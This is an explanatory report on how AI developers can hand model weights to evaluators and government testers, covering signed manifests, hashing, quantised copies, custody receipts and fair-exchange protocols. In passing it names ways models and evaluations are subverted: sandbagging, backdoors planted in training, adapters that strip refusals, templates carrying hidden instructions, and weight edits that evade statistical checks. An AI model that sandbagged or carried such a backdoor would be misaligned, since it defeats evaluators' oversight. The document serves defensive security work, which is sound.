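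Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear whether the Commission could insist on a copy of them.

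None of these published accounts records a developer handing a closed model's weights to an outside evaluator or a government tester. OpenAI did tell the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers about safety, that outside assessors "were provided" with early checkpoints of its o3 model. That could mean OpenAI delivered the files, but it also described early access to these versions, which could equally mean access through an API. The lack of a public record is especially weak evidence about governments, because neither side would announce a classified transfer. Developers do sometimes share restricted weights, as Meta did with researchers and Mistral did with an early-access customer.

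### Would a copy make the evaluator more independent?

An evaluator who queries a model remotely has to trust the developer about which model is answering. The developer could deliberately send the evaluator's questions to a more cautious version, or update the system halfway through the tests and forget to mention it. An evaluator with a frozen checkpoint on their own machine can rule out a later swap, but still needs proof that the files match the model the developer releases.

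The developer can also record the evaluator's questions. They may then end up in its training data, and the next model may score well because it was trained on them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator would struggle to check. A government may be unable to run some tests this way at all, because a question that tests knowledge of a particular weapon can itself be classified, and officials can't type it into a company's API. They need a machine whose traffic the developer can't see.

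A copy also remains available if the developer withdraws that version of the model, and another researcher would need the same version to repeat an evaluation. A promise from the developer to keep the old version available would work as well, for as long as the developer keeps that promise.

Much of the current dispute about independence, though, concerns what evaluators may publish, and moving the weights wouldn't settle that. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. In December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of a METR report on how far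 AI is speeding up the company's research. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A developer could attach all of these conditions to a transfer of the weights. An embedded evaluator with a firm right to publish can tell the public more than one who has the weights but has signed a strict non-disclosure agreement.

An evaluator who depends on the developer's money has a reason to please the developer, wherever the weights are. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled system of funding in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a partnership in which Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

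The main argument against moving the weights is that the evaluator then has to protect them. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key to an API for public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A stolen API key stops working once it is cancelled, but METR could not have disabled a stolen copy of a plaintext checkpoint.

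Evaluators also now want to examine much that the weights don't include, such as the training records that METR will study at OpenAI and the systems that monitor for misbehaviour when staff use a model internally. The evaluator would need the developer's software to run the model efficiently, so there would be more secrets to transport. And developers often change a model in the weeks before release. Charnock and colleagues note that after 20 business days the tested version may differ too much from the released one. An evaluator with its own copy needs another terabyte transferred, with new receipts, to test the new version, whereas one using an API can switch the same day.

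On balance, a developer should keep the weights unless someone has a good reason to run tests that the developer may not see. Even then, an isolated machine with encrypted weights is enough, because the tester needs to hide the tests but doesn't need the files in plaintext. A plaintext transfer would be more convenient for the tester, but that doesn't justify an irreversible risk.

In the one-terabyte example, the evaluator probably didn't need the drive that arrived on 2 June. It had only three weeks, or 15 working days, which is five fewer than the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and it would have spent some of that time setting up the model. If the evaluator had worked on the developer's systems, the checkpoint would have gone straight from the developer to the government tester, and the evaluator would never have had a copy to leak.

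| Purpose | Arrangement | What leaves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator measures dangerous capabilities | Remote queries | Replies |
| Evaluator measures rare behaviour or trains away refusals | Remote queries with output probabilities and fine-tuning | Replies and probabilities |
| Evaluator looks for sandbagging in the activations | Developer-hosted environment | Approved results |
| Evaluator audits how the developer trained and monitored the model | Embedded evaluators | A report, possibly with redactions |
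| Government tester runs classified tests | Isolated machine at the government tester | One terabyte of encrypted weights |
| Either tester wants the plaintext files for convenience | None; the developer refuses | Nothing |

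## Freezing and identifying the checkpoint

The developer and the tester have to agree on which model is being tested, whether or not the weights leave the developer. A name such as "the June checkpoint" isn't enough, since the developer may have saved several checkpoints that month. A signed list of hashes identifies one version exactly.

### What to freeze and sign

The developer first copies the checkpoint to storage that its training software can't write to, so that nothing changes during the process. Someone then has to collect every file that affects the model's behavior.

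| File | What it does | What a changed file could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers learned in training | Alter any behaviour |
| Configuration | Gives the number and size of the layers | Stop the model loading, or make it compute wrongly |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens and numbers them | Garble the input |
| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights, often from fine-tuning | Remove refusals or add a skill |
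| Prompt template | Wraps each message in standing text and markers | Slip in hidden instructions |
| Serving code | Loads the model and picks each token | Change how the model answers, or skip a filter |

Attackers can use the small files in a checkpoint, which people easily overlook. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on systems whose operators sign the weights but treat templates and configuration as ordinary editable text. The attack fails if the developer signs the whole bundle and the operator checks all of it when running the model.

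Some files also work only together, such as an adapter and its particular base model. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), no current tool tracks or enforces such links, so the manifest should name both. Serving code is the hardest part to pin down. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it depended on 11,508 further software packages. Instead of listing every package, a developer can pack the installed software into a single bundle, called a container image, and hash it like any other file.

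The developer then hashes each file, writes the names and hashes into the manifest in a fixed order and layout, and signs the manifest. This one signature covers every file, because changing a file alters its hash and changing the list invalidates the signature. In the one-terabyte example, the manifest has 250 lines for the weights and perhaps a dozen for the other files.

If the developer encrypts the weights for transfer, it should hash both the plaintext and the encrypted files. The recipient can check the encrypted files on arrival without a key, but only the plaintext hashes identify the model.

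*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and a later signature. It also notes the value of a second signature at publication.

The recipient checks the manifest's signature, hashes the files it received and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It should stop if a hash differs, a listed file is missing or an unlisted file is present. The developer's public key has to reach the recipient by a separate route, since anyone able to replace the files could also replace a key stored beside them. CoSAI advises checking again just before loading the model, in case somebody altered the files after the first check.

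### One hash for a terabyte

A manifest with one hash per file can show that a four-gigabyte file is damaged, but not where. A Merkle tree gives finer detail. Software cuts the data into blocks and hashes each one, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left hash, right hash)

The software repeats this on the results until one hash, the root, remains. If a level has an odd number of hashes, it adds a filler. The root identifies all the data, as an ordinary hash would.

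Treated as one continuous stream, the terabyte of weights divides into blocks of 1,048,576 bytes as follows:

10¹² / 1,048,576 ≈ 953,674.3

That makes 953,675 blocks, with the last one partly full. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. Nineteen rounds can handle at most 2¹⁹ = 524,288 blocks and twenty can handle 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so this tree has 20 levels above the blocks.

To prove that one block belongs to the checkpoint, the developer supplies the block's position and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes. The recipient hashes the block, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the final result equals the signed root, the block is genuine. The recipient doesn't need to read the other 953,674 blocks. If a transfer damages one block, the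 developer can resend that one-megabyte block instead of a whole file.

It is tempting to save time by checking only a random sample of blocks. If someone has altered m of the N blocks and the recipient checks k, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A recipient who checks 1% of the blocks has only a 1% chance of finding a single altered block, and about a 63% chance if there are 100. A small alteration can be enough to do harm, so the recipient should hash everything.

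Hashing everything adds little time if the recipient does it during the download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed downloads of up to 140 gigabytes. Doing so added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53% because the machine had to reread everything from disk. At the same rate, a separate pass over one terabyte would take about two hours and twenty minutes.

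*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moved the hashing onto the graphics processors that run the model. This lets an operator check the weights once they are in the processor's memory, which leaves less opportunity to alter them between the check and their use. With one hash function, hashing was up to 269 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. With SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions for, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the main test machine. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, so hashing times for a trillion-parameter model remain to be measured.

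Both sides must use the same hash function, block size and file order, or they will compute different roots from identical data. The manifest should state all three.

### The OpenSSF format and its keys

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard format for signed manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature is a separate file containing the list of hashes and one signature over the whole list, so the developer can add it without repackaging the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes software for the format that can hash whole files or pieces of them, using SHA-256 or BLAKE2.

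NVIDIA signs every model version in its public catalogue this way, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted the format too.

The format lets the developer sign with a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore. With a bare key, the recipient needs the developer's public key and a good reason to believe it is the right one. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the recipient already trusts, that a key belongs to a named organisation. Sigstore is a free signing service that ties signatures to online accounts.

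Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer can sign a model. The developer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that account that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature in a public append-only log. The recipient checks that the signature came from the expected account and appears in the log. The developer has no long-lived key to guard, but anyone who takes over the account can sign as the developer.

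| Method | What the recipient must know beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The developer's public key | A thief can use a stolen private key until someone notices |
| Certificate | Which authority to trust | Same as above, and the authority can make mistakes |
| Sigstore identity | The expected account and login provider | A thief can take over the account |

Kliukovkin's design favours a key or certificate for an isolated machine at a government tester, since checking a Sigstore identity normally requires contact with public servers. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for its signing software, also covers private Sigstore servers and keys held in hardware devices. A developer could use a private server to avoid recording the existence of an unreleased model in a public log.

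A message authentication code would be simpler than any of these, but it would be useless as evidence if the developer and the evaluator later disagreed about which files changed hands. Both parties share a secret and use it to compute a short code for the manifest. *Modelstamp* (2026) points out that anyone who has the secret can produce a valid code for different content. Either party could therefore have made the code.

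### Rules for senders and for recipients

CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF format and describes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign. An integrity claim ties a model to its hash, a provenance claim describes how the model was made, and a property claim might give its score on a test. CoSAI also sets out three levels of maturity. An organisation first signs the files, then links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from, and finally adds structured claims that software can check against a policy. The first level is enough to identify a checkpoint at a handoff, but a converted copy needs the second because the recipient wants to know which original it came from.

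Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, focus on the receiving end and propose a software gate that checks the signatures and claims, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a checkpoint from a public site has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing so a person can decide what to do.

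Neither document reports measured results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks the gate catches, how long it takes and how often it stops harmless models, while CoSAI's guidance includes no experiments. The evidence that checking is fast enough to be practical comes from timings like Kliukovkin's, which don't measure how much tampering these rules would prevent.

Quarantine makes sense for a company that downloads models from strangers. An evaluator expecting one checkpoint from one developer can be stricter and refuse to load anything that fails verification. Kliukovkin argues for refusing even when the signature is merely missing, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete it. The evaluator can resolve an innocent mistake with a phone call.

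### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature and matching hashes establish the origin and integrity of the files, provided that the developer's key or account was secure.

These checks don't show that the model is safe. Google, which helped to develop the signing software, calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" and notes that its guarantee depends on a trustworthy training system. If somebody had planted a backdoor during training, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored model, and every check would pass. Nobody can normally repeat a large training run and get identical weights, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a matching hash can't confirm that the developer made the checkpoint as described.

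Nor does a signature keep the files secret or stop anyone from copying them.

### Quantised and reformatted copies

A quantised copy, such as the leaked Miqu model, has new hashes that can't be traced to the original. At four bits, for example, each stored number has only 16 possible values, and the software chooses a scale for each small group of weights to limit rounding errors.

A recipient can confirm that a quantised copy came from a signed original by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether publishers provide enough information to do this in 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. None did, because none recorded the full environment used for the conversion.

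Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the conversions of eight files from four repositories whose publisher had released the originals and named the conversion software. With only that information, they reproduced one file exactly. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched on a common type of processor. One detail was the recipe, which determines which parts of a model are stored more precisely. The other was how the processor computes a × b + c. Some builds of the software round once at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change the choice of scale and therefore the stored weights.

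The conversion may also use a calibration file, which records how important each weight was on sample text. Liu and Tsai couldn't recreate the publisher's file even from the same text, and using their own version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the tables of numbers that make up the weights). The developer therefore has to supply the calibration file and list its hash in the manifest, along with the recipe, the software version, its build settings and the type of processor.

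The researchers tested small open models, mostly from one publisher, and didn't test conversion software that runs on graphics processors. A leading developer might face different obstacles, but it controls its own conversion and can record the details as it goes.

Comparing copies inexactly risks missing small changes to the weights. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes recording the rounding error in each layer and rejecting copies with unusually large errors. It is an individual internet draft, which anyone can submit and which has no standing as a standard, and it expired in October 2026. Liu and Tsai show how an attacker could get around a check of this general kind. By making very small changes to the weights for a single token, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All their statistical tests missed the changes, but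 an exact hash comparison would have caught them.

Even if repeating the quantisation gives an exact match, the original model could be malicious. Researchers have prepared full-precision models that misbehave only after quantisation, and quantising such a model correctly reproduces the same bad copy. If customers will use a quantised model, the evaluator should test the quantised files.

Harmless changes also alter hashes. Splitting the 250 weight files into 500 gives 500 new hashes without changing any weights. The GGUF software that Liu and Tsai used records the calibration file's location on the user's disk, so the same conversion can produce different files when run in different folders. Liu and Tsai avoided this by hashing each tensor separately. A developer can do the same and record each tensor's name, shape and number format with its hash. Tensor hashes don't cover the tokenizer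 and template, so the manifest also needs file hashes. If the developer marks each recipient's copy to help trace leaks, each copy needs its own manifest.

### Is the tested checkpoint the one in use?

Customers usually reach a model through the developer's servers and never see its files. The developer can change the model at any time without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

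To connect a test with a deployment, the evaluator should put the manifest's hash in its report, and the developer should sign a second manifest for the version it releases. If every line matches, the two manifests describe the same model. If only the prompt template differs, the evaluator can repeat the affected tests. If the weights differ because of quantisation, the record of the conversion has to link the released weights to the tested ones. The second manifest should also cover the system prompt and safety filters, because a result obtained with the filters on may not hold without them.

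This comparison relies on the developer's word that its servers run what the second manifest lists. Sharif's draft would have the server sign every answer together with the hash of the weights. But a dishonest developer could have the server attach the tested model's hash to another model's answers. An independent party, perhaps an embedded evaluator, therefore has to hash the files on the servers, or the hardware has to attest to what it is running. A check on one server doesn't cover the others, and the developer may send different customers to different versions.

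Identical files can produce different answers because models often sample tokens partly at random and different processors round differently. An evaluator who sees a slightly different score on the released model should compare the manifests before suspecting a swap.

### Missing files, movable labels and stolen keys

A missing file may not cause an obvious failure. A model without its prompt template, for example, may still answer, but less well, and the evaluator may mistake this for a weakness of the model. The developer can guard against this by sending a few test questions and the scores it got on them. If the evaluator's scores are much lower although every hash matches, someone probably left a file out of the manifest. Sigstore's software skips some files by default, such as Git's version-control files, so both sides should check what it has ignored.

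Labels such as "latest" or "v2" don't reliably identify a model because somebody can move them to a different set of files. An evaluator may approve a model under a label on Monday and download a different one under the same label on Tuesday. Comparing the hashes of the two downloads would reveal the change, and requesting the model by its hash prevents the problem.

Old checkpoints are harder to spot because their signatures are still valid. If the courier's drive held last month's checkpoint and its signed manifest, every check described so far would pass. The developer therefore has to tell the recipient in advance which manifest hash to expect for this handoff. The record of handoffs should include the same hash.

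A stolen signing key is worse, because a thief can use it to sign altered weights that pass as genuine. With Sigstore, the forged signature appears in the public log, and Sigstore advises developers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. A bare key comes with no such log, so the developer may first learn of the theft when a recipient asks about a checkpoint the developer never sent.

Once the developer discovers that its signing key was stolen, it has to revoke the key and tell every recipient. Recipients can't rely on the date in a signed manifest, because the thief can write any date into a forged one. Unless an independent log or timestamp shows when each signature was made, the developer has to re-sign its genuine checkpoints with a new key. Someone also has to update any machine without a network connection in person, because it will otherwise keep accepting the stolen key.

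## Exchanging the weights for a signed receipt

A manifest identifies the files in a checkpoint but doesn't record who has them, so the developer also needs a receipt. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) calls traditional certified mail weak because the receipt the addressee signs doesn't certify what was in the envelope. The paper's protocol for electronic certified mail requires a receipt that does. A receipt for weights can do this by including the hash of the manifest.

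### What the receipt contains

The one-terabyte example needs two receipts, one from the evaluator and one from the government tester. The evaluator could have run its tests on the developer's machines, but the example keeps both handoffs to show how receipts connect. This time, the developer has encrypted the files on the drive. With invented details, the receipts might look like this:

| Field | First receipt | Second receipt |
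|---|---|---|
| Handoff number | 1 | 2 |
| Manifest hash (shortened) | 7c41…e09b | 7c41…e09b |
| State of the files | Encrypted, no key received | Encrypted, no key received |
| Giver | Developer | Evaluator |
| Receiver | Evaluator | Government tester |
| Signatories | Test lead; security officer as witness | Custodian; deputy as witness |
| Time of signing | 2 June, 13:05 | 24 June, 12:30 |
| Purpose | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Classified tests |
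| Permitted machines | Server EV-07, no network | Server GT-02, no network |
| Onward transfer | To the government tester only, after notice to the developer | Forbidden |
| End date | 23 June | 30 September |
| Hash of previous receipt | None | 19ad…5f20 |

The manifest lists the hashes of both the plaintext and the encrypted files, so its own hash is the same whether or not the receiver can run the model. The receipt therefore needs a separate line for the state of the files (encrypted or plaintext).

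In the receipt, the evaluator promises to keep to the stated purpose, permitted machines and end date. Moving the weights to a server that isn't permitted on 10 June would break those terms, even if the copy never left the building. If the receipt recorded only a name and a time, the two sides could dispute what they had agreed.

The last line connects the receipts. If somebody alters the first receipt after 24 June, its hash will no longer match the one in the second. The government tester should also ask to see the first receipt before accepting the drive, to check that the developer allowed the evaluator to pass it on.

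### The order of the handoff

The developer sends the encrypted files first and the key last.

| Step | What happens | Position if the exchange stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer sends the encrypted files and the signed manifest | The evaluator has files it can't use |
| 2 | The evaluator hashes the encrypted files and compares them with the manifest | The evaluator can reject the files without having signed for them |
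| 3 | The evaluator signs the receipt | The developer has a receipt, but the evaluator still can't run the model |
| 4 | The developer provides the key | The evaluator can run the model |
| 5 | The evaluator decrypts the files, checks the plaintext hashes and signs a confirmation | Both sides have a complete record |

On 2 June, the test lead collects the drive at 10:20 and signs the courier's form, which covers only the sealed case. Hashing the terabyte takes about two hours and twenty minutes at the rate Kliukovkin measured, so the test lead can sign the receipt for the files at 13:05. The developer sends the key at 15:30, after checking that the server meets its conditions. It uses a different route from the drive's because a thief who intercepted both could decrypt the weights.

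In step 2, the evaluator can confirm that it has the right encrypted files but can't see what is in them. The developer may have encrypted last month's checkpoint by mistake, or be about to provide the wrong key. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe the same problem when a sender deposits a key with a third party. The sender gets a receipt for the key, but the receipt doesn't prove that the key will decrypt the item.

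The developer encrypts each of the 250 weight files with a different key. Before anyone signs, the evaluator tests for the worst mistakes by picking one file for the developer to unlock. If the developer has used the wrong checkpoint or the wrong set of keys, the error will almost certainly show in that file. If only one file is bad, the evaluator has a 1 in 250 chance of picking it, so they still have to check every file in step 5.

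### Who commits first?

Between 13:05 and 15:30, the developer has a signed receipt for weights that the evaluator can't use. A dishonest developer could withhold the key and, if its own staff later leaked the model, use the receipt to blame the evaluator. If the developer sent the key first, the evaluator could refuse to sign and later deny ever having had the model.

Computer scientists call this the problem of fair exchange. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998) defines an exchange as fair if it ends with either both sides having what they expected or neither having learned anything new about the other's item. One of its examples is certified mail, in which a message is exchanged for a receipt.

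Two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee this on their own. Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in *Fair Exchange*, quote the argument that Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi made in 1980 about exchanging signatures. Applied to weights, it goes as follows. Number all the messages in the exchange. Let a be the first message after which the developer can produce a valid receipt, and b the first after which the evaluator can decrypt the weights. A message gives new information only to the party that receives it, so one message can't satisfy both conditions:

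a ≠ b

If the evaluator sends the signed receipt first, the developer can keep it and withhold the weights, and if the developer sends the weights first, the evaluator can keep them and withhold the receipt. Adding more messages doesn't help, because one side must still get what it wants before the other.

In later work, Even and colleagues described the result more narrowly, as covering exchanges in which one message takes a party from knowing nothing about a signature to having all of it. Their protocol avoids this by having both sides reveal their secrets bit by bit. If one side stops early, each needs about the same amount of computing to find the rest of the other's secret.

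This works only if the two sides have similar computing power, an assumption Asokan considers unreasonable when an individual deals with a large organisation. If both sides stop with 40 bits of a key still secret, each has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys to test. A party that can test a billion keys a second will finish in about 18 minutes, but one that can test a million a second will need nearly 13 days. An AI developer is likely to have far more hardware than its evaluator.

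Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that even two honest parties can't guarantee a fair exchange if either might crash and messages can take any length of time. Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that this result is separate from Even and Yacobi's, which depends on someone deliberately withholding a message. An evaluator waiting for a key can't tell whether the developer's server has failed or is just slow. If the evaluator declares the exchange cancelled, the key may still arrive a minute later.

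### What the post office does for the two sides

The mail carrier solves the problem by holding the letter until the addressee signs. The carrier works for neither party, and can watch the addressee sign and hand over the letter in the same few seconds.

The direct electronic equivalent is a trusted third party that collects the weights and the signed receipt, checks them and passes them on. With plaintext weights, this would create another copy in another building. The third party needs to handle only the key, typically 32 bytes long, if the weights are encrypted.

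Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, proposed an exchange of this kind. Non-repudiation means that neither side can later convincingly deny its part. Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, set out the steps. The sender encrypts the message, attaches a label unique to this exchange, signs both and sends them to the receiver. The receiver, who cannot yet decrypt the message, returns a signed receipt. The sender then lodges the key with the third party, which signs the key and label together and puts them in a public directory. Both sides fetch this signed record.

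The sender ends up with the receipt and the key record, which together prove that the receiver had the encrypted message and could get the key. The receiver has the sender's signature and the same key record, which prove where the message came from. An evaluator would want this proof of origin if a developer later complained that the evaluator had tested an altered model.

Bella and Paulson checked these guarantees with Isabelle, software for verifying mathematical proofs. Their model covers any number of participants, any of whom can abandon an exchange at any point, and they repeated the checks with a spy who can forge messages. They showed that a judge can rely on the documents without having watched the network. The sender's evidence is slightly weaker than the receiver's, because the receiver may never have fetched the key. The time on the key record is still useful in a leak investigation,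 because it is the earliest the receiver could have got the key from the third party.

The evaluator's signature also has to cover the encrypted message. If the evaluator signed only a label, the developer could later attach that label to different files. Bella and Paulson's diagram of the protocol omits the encrypted message from the signature, though their formal model includes it.

The protocol needs two changes for weights. Publishing the key in a public directory would let anyone who had kept a copy of the encrypted files decrypt them, so the developer should first seal the key, meaning encrypt it so that only the evaluator's approved machine can open it. The developer may also never lodge the key with the third party, a weakness that Kim, Park and Baek identified in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol*. A deadline would help. For example,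 if the third party has recorded no key within 24 hours, the evaluator may delete the encrypted files, and the receipt then counts only as proof that the evaluator once had them.

### Calling the third party only in a dispute

A third party that handles every exchange costs money and can become a bottleneck. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner therefore developed "optimistic" protocols, in which the two sides normally deal directly with each other. They agree beforehand on the items and a third party. One side sends its item and, if the other does not respond, asks the third party to step in. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (1997) adapts Zhou and Gollmann's own protocol in the same way.

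The third party in an optimistic protocol is closer to the postal claims office than to the carrier at the door, because most senders never contact the claims office. But a claims office can only pay compensation, while the third party must be able to complete or cancel the exchange.

In the first optimistic protocols, only the side that sent first could call the third party, and only before a fixed deadline. Asokan later explained that an honest sender might miss a short deadline and lose its protection, while a long one might leave the other side waiting for days without knowing the outcome. In his revised protocols, either side can have the exchange settled at any time.

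Small mistakes in these protocols are easy to miss. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, shows how to exchange signatures and says the method could be adapted to encrypted data. In *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, Shmatikov and Mitchell used software to explore the possible runs of a contract-signing protocol by the same three researchers. They found that a dishonest participant could produce inconsistent versions of the contract or replay old messages, and they showed how to repair the protocol. A developer should use a published protocol that others have checked, and give each handoff its own number so that nobody can reuse an old receipt.

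Some unfairness remains even in a correct protocol. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that if one side waits before calling the third party, the other side can, for a while, choose whether the deal goes through. This advantage matters for a contract to buy shares whose price is moving, but much less for a receipt.

For weights, the bigger difficulty is giving the third party enough power. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes a third party with absolute authority, which can force a cheating participant to comply. It is hard to think of an organisation with that authority over both an American company and the British government. The developer could instead encrypt the key so that only the third party can decrypt it, and send it to the evaluator with the files, one of several methods that Pagnia and colleagues list. If the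 developer then withheld the key, the evaluator could take its signed receipt to the third party, which would decrypt the key and hand it over. But anyone who stole the third party's private key could unlock every checkpoint that developers had sent this way.

The developer is better off keeping the key and using a third party only to pass on the encrypted weights and record the time. An evaluator may occasionally sign for the files and never get the key. It will lose some time, but the lack of any record that the key was delivered will protect it from blame. Asokan calls this weak fairness, in which an honest party can prove its case afterwards. Letting the third party hold a copy of the key would give the evaluator a stronger guarantee, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the key from, and a stolen key could cause far more harm than a cancelled test.

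A secure chip could do some of the third party's work. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) describes such hardware as a proxy for the third party. In a transfer of weights, the chip might unseal the key only after receiving a signed receipt, though both sides would have to trust the chip's maker.

### Electronic registered delivery in EU law

An electronic registered delivery service is the closest legal counterpart to registered mail for files. The EU's eIDAS regulation defines it as a service that transmits data between parties, provides proof of sending and receipt, and protects the data against loss, theft, damage and unauthorised changes. Germany has regulated a national version, De-Mail, since 2011.

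A qualified service must meet stricter requirements. A Commission regulation from September 2025, summarised in Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen* (2025), sets reference standards for these services. It describes their aim as identifying the addressee with certainty and the sender with a high level of confidence.

The legal benefit comes from Article 43, which the European Commission's *Legal effect of an electronic registered delivery service* reproduces. Courts may not reject data from an ordinary service as evidence merely because it is electronic or because the service isn't qualified. If the service is qualified, they presume four things:

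- the data are intact
- the identified sender sent them
- the identified addressee received them
- the recorded date and time of sending and receipt are accurate

A party that disputes any of these would normally have to bring evidence against it. The UK's copy of the article has the same wording.

The presumption doesn't cover whether the addressee could decrypt the data, who else saw them or what happened to them after delivery. It also doesn't identify which employee opened the message if the addressee is an organisation.

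Services of this kind are built for documents, and a terabyte of weights may be too large for them. The developer can send the signed manifest through the service and get the receipt back the same way, while the encrypted files travel separately. The presumption then covers the manifest and the receipt but not the weights. The hashes link the weights to both documents, provided the evaluator checked the files before signing. An American court wouldn't have to apply Article 43, so a US developer and evaluator would need to write similar rules into their contract.

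### By network or by courier

A courier is slow but can carry a lot. In the example, the drive leaves the developer at 09:10 on 1 June and reaches the test lead at 10:20 the next day, a journey of 90,600 seconds. The average speed is

8 × 10¹² bits / 90,600 seconds ≈ 88 million bits per second

which is slower than many office connections. Someone also has to copy the files onto the drive and off it again. At 200 megabytes per second, each copy takes about 83 minutes. A 10-gigabit link would finish the whole transfer in under 15 minutes. The courier catches up only with larger shipments, since ten drives in one case travel as fast as one.

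| | Network | Encrypted drive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the journey | Server logs at both ends | Courier's forms, seal and case number |
| Possible extra copies of the encrypted files | Storage services, backups, anyone recording the traffic | Anyone who has the drive long enough to read it |
| Sign of loss | Transfer fails, and the sender can repeat it | Drive doesn't arrive |
| Left over afterwards | Temporary files on servers | The drive itself |
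| Risk to the receiver | Needs a connected machine | Drive may carry malicious software |

Losing an encrypted drive is embarrassing but not disastrous as long as the key is safe. But with either method, somebody could copy the encrypted files and wait, perhaps for years, for the key to leak. The developer should therefore use a new key for every handoff and delete the temporary copies. In the example, the evaluator can't forward its own drive to the government tester. The developer has to encrypt the same plaintext again, which changes the hashes of the encrypted files and the manifest, so the second receipt needs a new manifest hash.

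Someone has to carry the files to an isolated machine on a drive for at least the last few metres, so a government tester with such a machine may as well have the drive delivered. In other cases, the developer should normally choose a network transfer because it is quicker and involves fewer people.

### How receipts go wrong

Busy people sign for things they haven't checked. Suppose the drive holds the wrong files, but at 10:25, before anyone has opened it, the test lead copies the manifest hash from the developer's email into the receipt. The receipt will then show that the evaluator received the June checkpoint, when it never did. If that checkpoint leaks, investigators will waste time investigating the evaluator.

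The developer can prevent this with a challenge. It sends a fresh random number, and the evaluator's software hashes that number together with the encrypted files. The developer does the same with its own copy and compares the results. Nobody can work out the correct hash from the manifest alone, so the evaluator's software has to read the files. It can compute the hash in the same pass as the ordinary check.

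Each signatory needs a personal key, preferably on a hardware token, and the evaluator has to revoke it when that person leaves. If six people at the evaluator share an "evaluations team" signing account, the signature still commits the organisation, but nobody can tell who accepted the drive. The evaluator might also later claim that a former employee had kept the password.

An unreported onward transfer, like a secret copy, leaves no entry in the custody record. If the evaluator lent the weights to a subcontractor on 12 June without a receipt, an honest subcontractor could ask for the previous receipt and notice that the rule allows transfers only to the government tester. If the evaluator passed on only encrypted files, the subcontractor would also need a key from someone. Neither safeguard works if the evaluator gives plaintext weights to someone who doesn't ask for the previous receipt.

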